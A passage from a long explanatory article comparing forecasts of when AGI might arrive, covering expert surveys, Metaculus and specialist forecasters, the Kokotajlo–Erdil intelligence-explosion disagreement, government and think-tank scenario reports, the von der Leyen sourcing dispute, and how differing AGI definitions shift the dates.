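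The post's first complaint was that respondents might take the "slow" scenario as the least that could happen. In that scenario, AI can handle roughly half of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. The post called this "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". An author of the LEAP report replied that panelists only had to choose the closest description, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The author added that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Since the post considered the same scenario close to AGI, this suggests that people disagree almost as much about what AI can do today as about what it will do in 2030.

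The other complaint was that the institute asked for vote shares and then reported them as probabilities. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" should answer 30%, and so should someone who is 99% sure. The post compared this to an election forecast, where predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote is different from giving them a 55% chance of winning.

A panelist's forecast of vote shares matches her probabilities only if she reports the average share she expects and she expects the panel to judge the outcome correctly. Suppose she thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects everyone to choose "rapid" if it happens and nobody to choose it otherwise. The average share she expects is then 0.23 × 100% + 0.77 × 0%, which is 23%, the same as her probability. If she reports the single most likely share, she will answer 0%. If she expects the panel to misjudge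 what happened, even the average will differ from her probability, as titotal's calculation showed. The institute can't tell from the answers which panelists reported the average and which reported the most likely share.

By December 2025, the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), to describe the 23% figure as a share of the vote.

The AGI forecast largely escapes this objection, because there the institute asked for a real probability, though one about the panel's verdict.

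Wording could still affect the date. The same post cites an earlier survey by the institute in which the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" and were given examples such as lightning strikes. The report's author replied that measuring tiny probabilities is a special difficulty, and that the institute was running tests of framing within LEAP. The reply is fair, because few people think AGI by 2100 is a one-in-a-million event. But ESPAI's 56-year gap shows that wording may shift dates by decades even for events that people consider likely.

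### Whether AGI needs a new idea

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to lead to AGI. The question wasn't about dates, though sceptics often quote the result as evidence against early ones. A researcher could doubt that scaling will be enough and still expect AGI soon, because someone may find what else is needed. Hassabis holds roughly this view. "Current methods" also keep changing, and a respondent who doubted the methods of 2025 can accept that the models of 2026 are much better, as long as something other than scale improved them.

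A smaller poll shows how many researchers combine the two views. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the technology publication Cybernews asked 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. The Romanian site Playtech reported the results in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026):

| When AGI will arrive | Share |
|---|---|
| It already exists | 22.3% |
| Within two years | 24.3% |
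| In three to five years | 19.4% |
| Never | 3.9% |

In the same poll, 52.4% said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and about 66% thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 18% of the sample must have given both answers, even if all of the other 34%, who chose a later date, "never" or no date, thought a breakthrough was necessary. Presumably most of those who gave both answers expect the breakthrough soon.

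These dates are much earlier than ESPAI's or LEAP's, partly because Cybernews counted as AGI any system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for. The sample may also explain some of the difference. With 103 respondents, chance alone could shift a share near 50% by about ten points either way, and people who agree to an online poll about AGI may be unusually interested in it. The poll is useful for showing how views combine, but it is a poor way to find out when researchers in general expect AGI.

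### Open platforms and specialist forecasters

Metaculus runs two main AGI questions. On 26 July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed a median of August 2028 for "weakly general AI", with about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the stricter "first general AI system", with about 1,900. The range of likely dates is also wide. In February, according to 80,000 Hours, forecasters gave the stricter milestone a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and 50% by 2033.

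80,000 Hours considers the stricter question too hard because it includes general robotic abilities, which lag behind the rest of AI. It also considers the question too easy in another respect, because it doesn't require long stretches of independent work or new scientific insight, so a system could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The robotics requirement may determine the forecast date. In December 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum post pointed out that Metaculus expected household robots that can do various chores only in mid-2032, a few months before the current date for general AI. If so, the 2032 date is a poor guide to when AI could do most office work, which might come earlier.

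The specialist team Samotsvety used the same definition in 2023, when it gave AGI about a 28% chance by 2030. 80,000 Hours infers a chance of roughly 25% by 2029, the same as the Metaculus figure of February 2026, though the Samotsvety forecast is now old. LEAP's superforecasters also have a good forecasting record, but their median is 2047, so the difference is more likely to come from how closely the two groups follow AI.

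Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, gives his dates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He bases the early dates on METR's time horizons, which have been growing exponentially and would pass human level near the start of his range if that growth continued. The later dates allow for possible obstacles. Improvement may get harder near the top of the human range, where there is less training data. Models may never learn to remember well enough. A worldwide shortage of computing power, which he expects around 2028, could slow everything down. After 2045 he leaves room for being "fundamentally wrong about everything". He also thinks AI may be adopted slowly, with only a 50% chance that it will be doing half of knowledge work within ten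 years of being able to do 90% of it.

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, forecasts when AI will automate its own development. According to 80,000 Hours, AI 2027 gave roughly a 25% chance that "superhuman coders" would arrive in 2027. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler version of the project's model, with only eight parameters, which put 99% automation of AI research and development at about 2032. The simpler model is easier to check because it makes fewer assumptions, but it shares the original's basic structure, so it can't show whether that structure is right.

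### Kokotajlo and Erdil on an intelligence explosion

By November 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project and used to work at OpenAI, thought an intelligence explosion was coming in 2027 after all, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster, much like the loop that Amodei described at Davos. In a discussion that month with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at above 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%.

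This disagreement is clearer than most in the field because both men were forecasting the same event by the same date. Kokotajlo's number could leave almost a 50% chance that the event does not happen by the end of 2028, although his remark about 2027 sounds like a flat prediction. Erdil's 20% is still a substantial chance that it does happen.

A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1. To move from 20% to 50%, Erdil would need evidence that is four times as likely to appear if an explosion is coming as if one is not.

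In a report of 5 November, four METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. They measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

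This is probably weaker than four-to-one evidence. Kokotajlo would expect the pace to double on the way to an explosion, but it would also double if AI sped up research for a while and then ran into a shortage of chips. Anthropic also redacted the most important data, which McCandlish said could have helped competitors. One sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among those most alarmed by the trend, agreed that the debate needs much more concrete evidence. Critics also noted that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access.

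Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had already written that he would radically shorten his timelines if Mythos had really made Anthropic's employees four times as productive, according to the title of an essay on the reading list in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* METR's twofold estimate is for the pace of development, not the productivity of individual staff, so it doesn't settle whether his condition holds.

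Forecasters were more doubtful about a threefold speed-up before the METR report came out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked whether AI progress over the next few years could match the six years of advances from 2018 to 2024 in just two years. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. Estimates rose to only 18% for a future in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long research projects. The safety report notes that good test results might not carry over to research, partly because real projects have vague goals and it can take a long time to find out whether a new algorithm has made a model better.

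Many of the researchers who would build such systems accept that automated research could lead to an intelligence explosion. Those interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described much the same path, in which AI first makes researchers faster, then takes over parts of projects while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research cycles alone. All but two were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as if it followed naturally from the last stage. The interviewees differed greatly on how soon it might come and how fast it would go.

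Alexander notes that research progress depends on both talent and computing power, and that nobody has seen what happens when a laboratory has far more talent than computing power. This may be the most important unknown. If a million AI researchers are all waiting for the same chips, the explosion "could fizzle out completely". If they can think of much better uses for those chips, progress could go almost straight up. He thinks nobody knows which will happen, and says even the AI Futures Project, whose modelling he admires, has low confidence on this question.

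### How far apart the independent dates are

| Who | When | What they forecast | Early date | 50% date | Late date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI researchers | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | | 2042 | |
| ESPAI researchers | December 2024 | Machines able to do every occupation | | 2098 | |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree AGI exists, if they do so before 2100 | 25% by 2039 | 2050 | 75% by 2065 |
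| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | | 2047 | |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | 25% by 2029 (February figure) | October 2032 | |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | | August 2028 | |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | AGI, by Metaculus's stricter definition | 28% by 2030 | | |
| Scott Alexander | Undated | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027 | 2034 | 75% by 2045 |
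| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | | Before 2029 (above 50%) | |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | 20% before 2029 | | |

Apart from the date for the question about every occupation, the 50% dates run from 2028 to 2050. The early end overlaps with the executives' dates. Metaculus's date for weakly general AI falls a few months before Hassabis's October estimate begins, and Kokotajlo's 2027 matches Amodei's forecast. Some people who don't run AI companies also expect something like AGI this decade.

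The groups' medians also differ by no more than the uncertainty within one group. The earliest and latest medians are 22 years apart, while the LEAP experts' 25% and 75% dates are 26 years apart. A LEAP expert with typical views could consider the Metaculus forecast early but not absurd.

The forecasts with the earliest dates come from a small circle. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Alexander all worked on AI 2027, Lifland is one of Samotsvety's leaders, and Kwa's model simplifies the AI Futures Project's. These forecasts may well be right, but they share people, arguments and in one case equations, so their agreement shouldn't count as several independent confirmations. Metaculus is the main source of early dates outside that circle, and its forecasters can read what the circle publishes.

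## What do government reports say about timing?

Surveys and forecasting groups attach a year or a probability to AGI, while official reports mostly describe several ways the next few years could go and leave readers to judge which is most likely. The best known is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review published in February 2026 and chaired by Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal. The series grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio's team wrote that plausible paths to 2030 run from "incremental or even plateauing progress to rapid acceleration", with "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely".

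### The evidence behind the range

The team starts with the inputs to AI progress. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, has grown about fivefold a year for the largest models. Analyses the team cites suggest this growth could continue until about 2030 before chips or electricity run short. By then the largest training runs would need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power, and the team thinks new American power infrastructure can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts.

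The team puts this growth at 125-fold by 2030 in its list of key points but at roughly 3,000-fold in the main text. The two figures probably cover different numbers of years, since fivefold annual growth gives 125 after three years and 3,125 after five. Algorithms are also becoming two to six times more efficient each year, which compounds to between 32-fold and about 7,800-fold over five years.

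Nobody can reliably use these inputs to predict when AI will gain a particular ability. The team gives the example of addition, where models suddenly became much better with large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, instead of improving gradually as they grew. Future spending is also uncertain. The largest training runs cost about $500 million in computing, the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion, and companies could cut back sharply if revenue disappoints. But AI might speed up AI research, the feedback loop Amodei and Hassabis argued about at Davos.

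The team came closest to a dated forecast when discussing software. AI systems could complete well-specified programming tasks that take a person half an hour, with an 80% success rate, and the length of those tasks had been doubling about every seven months. If that continued, the systems would complete tasks that take a person several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. The team warned that the test tasks leave out complications of real projects, such as missing information and the need to coordinate with colleagues.

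Progress on this measure was soon faster than forecast. METR's May 2026 result for Mythos was just over three hours at the same success rate. That is about 2.6 doublings from half an hour, which would have taken 18 months at the old pace. If the half-hour figure describes the best models of late 2025, the trend would have reached three hours in mid-2027, roughly a year after a model did. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained why they were updating the report's 2025 edition before the next one was due. They published that update in October 2025 and another in November.

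### Scenarios for 2030

The team borrowed its picture of 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, wrote four scenarios and judged all of them plausible:

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster after about 1960 |
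| Progress slows | The work of a useful assistant, though it can't reliably learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take a person a month, with people giving high-level direction | Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Everything a human remote worker can do, while robots still lag behind people | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 |

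In the last scenario, AI matches or surpasses people in cognitive tasks, which is close to what most people mean by AGI. So an OECD paper treats both a plateau and something like AGI by 2030 as plausible. Hassabis might not accept the last scenario as AGI, because his definition includes robotics.

The "Progress continues" scenario is also more ambitious than it sounds. Starting from half an hour at the end of 2025 and doubling every seven months, the task length reaches about seven working days at the start of 2030 and 24 at the end. The scenario's month-long tasks therefore require the seven-month doubling to hold for the whole of 2030, or a somewhat faster trend. In the stall scenario, Hobbs and colleagues have progress levelling off after 2025. METR's record has risen several-fold since then, so a stall looks less likely than it did in February, though a plateau could still begin later.

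The British government's science office, GO-Science, sets out five scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030*, from Slow Burn to Take-Off. It groups them by whether progress in AI capabilities has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. The scenarios also differ in how controllable AI is, how widely people adopt it, how it affects jobs and how far countries cooperate. The PDF edition, *AI 2030 Scenarios*, carries a notice that it is "not a statement of government policy". In an earlier edition, *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, GO-Science wrote that scenarios "are not predictions".

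A few policy researchers do name years. RAND, a non-profit American research organisation, cites a 2025 assessment of Europe's position in which Maximilian Negele and colleagues concluded that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. The words "or earlier" leave the range with no early limit, and "plausibly" could mean a probability of 10% or 60%.

### Why official reports avoid a date

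No government had to endorse the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel, which gave technical feedback, but the writers had full discretion over the content. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, isn't on the published list of nominating countries. The report has a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of Bengio or of the governments that supported it. Hobbs and colleagues' paper has a similar disclaimer about the OECD and its members.

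Disagreement among the contributors probably matters more. The safety report's writing group includes Tom Davidson, whose model of AI-driven research suggests that the last stages of automation could take a few years instead of decades. It also includes Sayash Kapoor. He and Arvind Narayanan, one of the report's senior advisers, have argued that institutions will take a long time to absorb AI. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI sent reviewers, as did dozens of civil-society groups. A single median date would have hidden the disagreement, and some contributors might have refused to endorse it.

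The writers also had to summarise existing research, so they could report a probability only if somebody had already published one. They included the pilot study on compressing six years of progress into two, and a forecast that gave a 50% chance of AI reaching certain scores on a mathematics test. But published evidence takes time to accumulate. When the United Nations' new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI launched its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026, it warned that governments that wait for clear evidence may act too late. The panel also warned that current safeguards can't keep up with the growth in AI's capabilities, which could be true whether AGI is five years away or thirty.

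Planning is another reason to prefer scenarios. A ministry that wants to know whether its schools policy would still work if AI progressed very fast needs a description of that future more than its probability. GO-Science designed its scenarios for this kind of planning and offers to help departments apply them.

### What a range hides

Two officials could both accept the OECD scenarios and still disagree about timing. One might give "progress accelerates", the scenario with human-level AI by 2030, a 10% chance and the other 40%, and nothing in the paper would give either a reason to change their estimate. Hassabis's forecast from Davos and the LEAP experts' much later one both fit the range of scenarios, so supporters of either forecast could cite the paper.

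Readers who want a probability for each scenario will probably invent one, and the layout may influence their guess. Four scenarios side by side suggest 25% each, though Hobbs and colleagues never claimed that. GO-Science's five scenarios fall into three groups, so at least one group contains two or more. A reader who treated all five as equally likely would give that group at least a 40% chance just because GO-Science wrote more than one scenario for it.

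The range is also so wide that whatever happens by 2030 will probably resemble one of the four scenarios, so the outcome won't reveal much about the writers' judgement. The executive summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does lean slightly towards continued improvement, which Bengio's team considers consistent with current trends. Readers can miss this when governments summarise the range of possibilities. The Australian government's summary, for instance, lists slowing or plateauing first.

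Asking the more than 100 experts who contributed to the report to divide 100 points between the four scenarios would have taken little effort. Their answers would have shown whether "little consensus" meant that most experts had similar, uncertain forecasts or that they had split into groups that were confident in different forecasts. If most experts are uncertain, officials can hedge and wait for evidence, but if the experts are split, it would help to find out what each group knows or assumes that the others don't.

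### A company date in a Commission speech

On 20 May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued for a flexible EU budget at the Annual EU Budget Conference. During the negotiations over the current budget, she said, the Commission had expected AI to "approach human reasoning" only around 2050, but it now expected this "already next year". The Lifeboat Foundation's *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026* quotes her conclusion that nobody could tell where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period.

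Kris Shrishak, a researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, later obtained the Commission's account of its sources. On 10 November 2025 the council published an open letter in which 73 scientists from Europe, the UK and North America asked von der Leyen to withdraw the claim, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). According to the part of the letter reproduced in a blog post, *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), the Commission disclosed after a lengthy process that it had relied on statements by Amodei, Huang and Altman. The signatories called these "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology".

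This is the critics' reading of the Commission's reply, but the council put the reply on its website, so others can check it. The National (2025) also reported that Huang's statements were among the sources. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reported that the signatories asked von der Leyen to retract her AI comment, evaluate companies' marketing claims carefully and seek impartial scientific evidence. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), they also thought that relying on such claims made it harder for the Commission's staff to judge AI companies while regulating them. Within a week the letter had more than 200 signatures.

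The objection to von der Leyen's sourcing is strong. She presented the change from 2050 to 2026 as a 24-year move in one forecast, but the 2026 date came from company leaders, and she gave no source for the 2050 date. The 2050 date resembles independent forecasts of the time, such as Ajeya Cotra's much-cited 2020 model, which had a median of around 2050. If it came from that kind of source, some of the apparent progress came from asking different people.

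The letter makes a weaker case that she was wrong. A company's motive for making a forecast doesn't make the forecast false, and no one can offer the "formal proof" the signatories found missing, whether the date is early or late. AI Impacts' 2023 survey, with its 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, would have supported a more careful version of her remark. "Approach human reasoning" is too vague to check, even now that her date has come. Her case for a flexible budget didn't depend on the date. It required only that the future be hard to predict, and Bengio's team agrees that it is.

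Shrishak and Birhane (2025) argued in *AI Hype is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that similar expectations had already shaped the Commission's AI Continent plan, which anticipates a leap in capabilities from the next generation of models. In the United States, Anthropic gave its forecast directly to the government. Responding in March 2025 to a request for comments on the planned AI Action Plan, the company predicted that "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

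### RAND's advice to officials

RAND's 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, is mainly for American officials in the agencies, Congress and national security, but it isn't a government document, because RAND paid for it from its own income and gifts. Large language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the text, while four researchers directed and checked it. The researchers corrected made-up references and overconfident claims in the drafts, and reported no sign that the errors pushed the analysis in one direction. Still, the models come from companies whose leaders' forecasts the review discusses, so those passages deserve extra care.

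RAND researchers recommend that officials stop debating the exact probability of AGI and use forecasts as scenarios to plan for. Defence planners already do this for a war over Taiwan. They plan for it without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and would be very damaging. The researchers add that a bare probability is often little use to an official. A 20% chance of some event doesn't show whether a given policy would make it 10% or 30%, so they would like forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the timeline changes under a different investment or diplomatic strategy.

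This is enough to decide which plans to write, but not how much to spend on each. Priya and Marek would agree to prepare for human-level AI by 2030 but disagree about whether to move a tenth of a research budget or half of it. Lead time also matters. In exercises RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had.

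RAND's researchers would handle changing evidence with triggers, observable events that make officials revisit their assumptions. They give two examples that should count against the longer timelines:

- AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own.
- AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.

One argument is that safety rules should be triggered by what AI can do, while workforce policy can wait for measurable effects on jobs.

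Both examples may leave little time to act. A two-week project is about 80 hours of work. METR's record at an 80% success rate was about three hours in May 2026, so reaching 80 hours would take roughly 4.7 more doublings. That would happen in early 2029 if the record doubles every seven months, or at the end of 2027 if it doubles every four. If Amodei's Davos forecast is right, officials who wait for this trigger may have months at most. The share of AI research that AI has automated is harder to observe, because the companies hold the data and the researchers expect individual laboratories to be reluctant to share it. The researchers suggest that the industry agree on common measurements and that governments monitor several indicators far more often than once a year.

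RAND's researchers include leaders of the top laboratories among the "credible forecasters" who expect AGI within one to four years, which from early 2026 means 2027 to 2030. If those leaders are right, governments will have to prepare much faster than the review proposes, or they may not be ready in time. The researchers consider this a reason to hurry rather than to give up on preparing. But they don't treat the companies' spending as independent support for the early dates, because the biggest investors are often the firms that make the boldest claims about timing.

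The RAND review largely assumes that investment and progress will continue at some rate. It doesn't work through a long stagnation, which Hobbs and colleagues treated as a separate scenario. An official who read only the RAND review would be better prepared for a surprise in 2028 than for a decade of little progress.

In July 2026 CFR (the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank) published a survey of 350 foreign-policy experts about the world in 2035. The published findings don't include a date for AGI, but they show a disagreement that affects one. About 46% expected only a few actors to be able to build frontier AI, and 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to. CFR suspects that the first group thinks ever larger models will keep bringing gains, while the second expects breakthroughs that make AI smaller and cheaper. Either could bring AGI early, but officials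 would have different things to watch, such as the size of data centres in the first case or the abilities of cheap models in the second. Only 5% of respondents expected domestic regulators and courts to keep up with AI's development, and more than 70% said the most likely trigger for change was a serious accident.

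## Do the two sides mean the same thing by AGI?

Von der Leyen's "human reasoning" was too vague to check. Even more careful forecasters often use "AGI" for very different systems. Some mean AI that outperforms an ordinary worker, and others mean AI that outperforms a Nobel laureate. Some include manual work such as surgery and plumbing, and others don't. A forecaster with an easier target will give an earlier date, so part of the gap between executives' and outsiders' dates could come from their different definitions.

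### What each definition requires

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". A system could therefore fail at a large minority of jobs and still qualify. OpenAI also doesn't specify how to measure value. Measuring it by wages gives more weight to software and finance, while measuring it by number of workers gives more weight to shops, farms and nursing homes.

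Amodei dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It would use a computer as a remote worker does and work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It would have no body but could operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

Elon Musk, who founded xAI, used a standard that sounds even higher. In April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI "smarter than the smartest human" would probably arrive within two years. He didn't explain which abilities count, and the choice matters because computers have beaten the best humans at chess since the 1990s. Hassabis requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, including robotics, and proposes his Einstein test to check for scientific originality.

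Surveys need more exact definitions. AI Impacts asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It also asked about full automation of labour, meaning that, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the job better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, it told respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

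In a survey published in 2016, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used "HLMI" for machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is a much lower bar than AI Impacts' definition, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply, so "HLMI" dates from the two surveys refer to different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the RAND review, mistakenly attributes the older wording to AI Impacts' survey.

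For LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote to the institute's article describes the target differently, as a commercial system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person in a profession is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile. The footnote doesn't mention cost.

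The word "every" probably adds more difficulty to LEAP's definition than the percentile does. Suppose there are 200 such occupations, and a system has a 99% chance of passing in each. If the chances were independent, it would pass in all 200 only 13% of the time (0.99 to the power of 200). They aren't independent, because a system that can do an accountant's job can probably do an auditor's, so the true figure would be higher. But a single profession that the system couldn't do would still delay AGI under LEAP's definition, while making no difference under OpenAI's charter.

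Metaculus needs criteria that somebody can check. Its stricter question, the "first general AI system", requires a single system to do four things:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges who are trying to catch it out can send text, images and audio;
- follow written instructions to assemble a complicated model car, given suitable robotic hardware;
- average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with no subject below 75%;
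- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

The four tests for "weakly general AI" are an easier Turing test, a language-understanding test, the mathematics section of the SAT (a US university admissions exam), and an old Atari game that the system must learn within 100 hours of play. None involves a physical object.

| Definition | Whom it must beat | Physical work | Cost limit | Who decides |
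|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | People, at most valuable work | Not excluded | None | Not specified |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | Nobel laureates, in most fields | Only through a computer | None | Not specified |
| Musk | The smartest human | Not specified | None | Not specified |
| Hassabis | People, across all cognitive abilities | Included | None | Not specified, but he suggests a test |
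| HLMI | Workers, at every task | Included | Cheaper than people | Each respondent |
| Full automation of labour | Workers, in every occupation | Included | Cheaper than people | Each respondent |
| LEAP | 90th-percentile professionals | Excluded | Five times human cost | A majority of the panel |
| Metaculus, stricter question | Fixed test scores | Model car | None | Published criteria |

None of the executives' definitions of AGI includes a cost limit or an outside judge. Altman could therefore announce AGI when he thinks the label fits, but LEAP's definition wouldn't be met until most of a panel of several hundred people agreed that it had been.

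### Ability, use and effect

The RAND review separates three events that people often confuse. Capability existence is when a system with the ability first exists, most likely inside the company that built it. Operational deployment is when people have built it into widely used products or ways of working. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects things like productivity, jobs or national security. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

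The delay between these stages can be long. American factories began adopting electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. AI should spread faster because companies can deliver software over the internet. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months. RAND's researchers add that very capable AI might help with its own deployment.

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander forecasts AGI in 2034 and a median delay of ten years between AI being able to do work and being widely used for it. Adding the two gives roughly 2044 for AI doing half of knowledge work, though medians don't add up exactly. He gives a 25% chance that the delay is under three years. He compares it to the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most jobs. An article quoting his 2034 date and another quoting 2044 would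 seem to report conflicting forecasts.

Altman's and Amodei's AGI forecasts are about the first stage. The questions on HLMI and full automation of labour are too, because they are about feasibility. LEAP's definition falls slightly later, since the system has to be on sale, though not in use. A laboratory that kept such a system for its own research could fulfil Altman's forecast without meeting LEAP's definition.

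This difference probably adds months or a few years to LEAP's date. Companies have usually sold their strongest models soon after training them, although safety rules could keep a future one off the market. The cost limit might add time too. A system that cost twenty times as much as a worker would meet LEAP's limit after two years if its cost halved each year. Neither condition could explain the decades between LEAP's median and the executives' dates, unless something stopped companies from selling the system.

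### How far wording moves the dates

The best evidence that wording matters comes from AI Impacts' surveys. In the 2024 round, respondents expected full automation of labour in 2098, 56 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The gap was larger in earlier rounds, at 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

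The gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too, or be very close to it. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues analysed the 2022 and 2023 rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and wrote, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts." They noted that the two questions differ in more than one word.

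One difference is the order of the questions. Before asking about full automation, the organisers asked when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then asked respondents to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and to predict when that would happen. They did not ask the HLMI group to think of the hardest task. A respondent who has just thought about a job such as midwifery will probably give a late date for "all occupations".

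Only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, so people asked about full automation could allow for wars, pandemics or bans on AI. This probably explains only a small part of the gap. Adding a 20% chance that the event never happens by 2100 moved LEAP's median by about seven years, and a similar allowance would have to move the researchers' date by more than fifty years to explain the gap.

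Respondents may also have thought about adoption even though the organisers told them not to. The word "occupation" brings to mind employers, licences and customers who want a human, whereas "task" brings to mind a test. Respondents may also have counted a shortage of robots. According to People Matters' *Anthropic researcher warns superhuman AI could make humans permanently unemployable by 2027*, Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, personally expects broadly superhuman AI around the end of 2027 but thinks such a shortage could delay the automation of physical jobs. Under AI Impacts' wording, the shortage shouldn't count, because it is enough that the machines could be built, but respondents answering quickly could easily forget that. Even RAND's researchers describe full automation of labour as requiring "economic deployment", which the question excludes.

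The curve-fitting may widen the gap further. In the 2023 round, the organisers asked half of the respondents for the chance that a milestone would be reached within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. If someone thought full automation unlikely within 50 years, the organisers had to infer the later probabilities from a fitted curve. Adamczewski warns about this kind of judgement call, which matters more for the combined 50% date for full automation, 2116, than for a date in 2047.

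The HLMI date also depended on the format of the question. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put the 50% point in 2040, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it in 2057. The organisers assigned people to the two versions at random, so the 17-year difference almost certainly comes from the format. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022. They don't explain it, but people may be reluctant to give a high probability to such a dramatic change within as little as 20 years, whereas people asked for the 50% year have to name one.

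This format effect probably doesn't explain why LEAP's date is so late. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the year, the format that produced earlier dates in AI Impacts' survey, and executives also tend to talk in years.

Grace and colleagues also estimated the date a third way, by asking researchers what share of the progress to human level their own area had made since they started working in it, and extending that rate forward. At that rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation, which suggests that the full-automation answer is the outlier. But this method assumes a constant rate of progress, and most respondents reported that progress in their area had sped up.

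### The systems of late 2026

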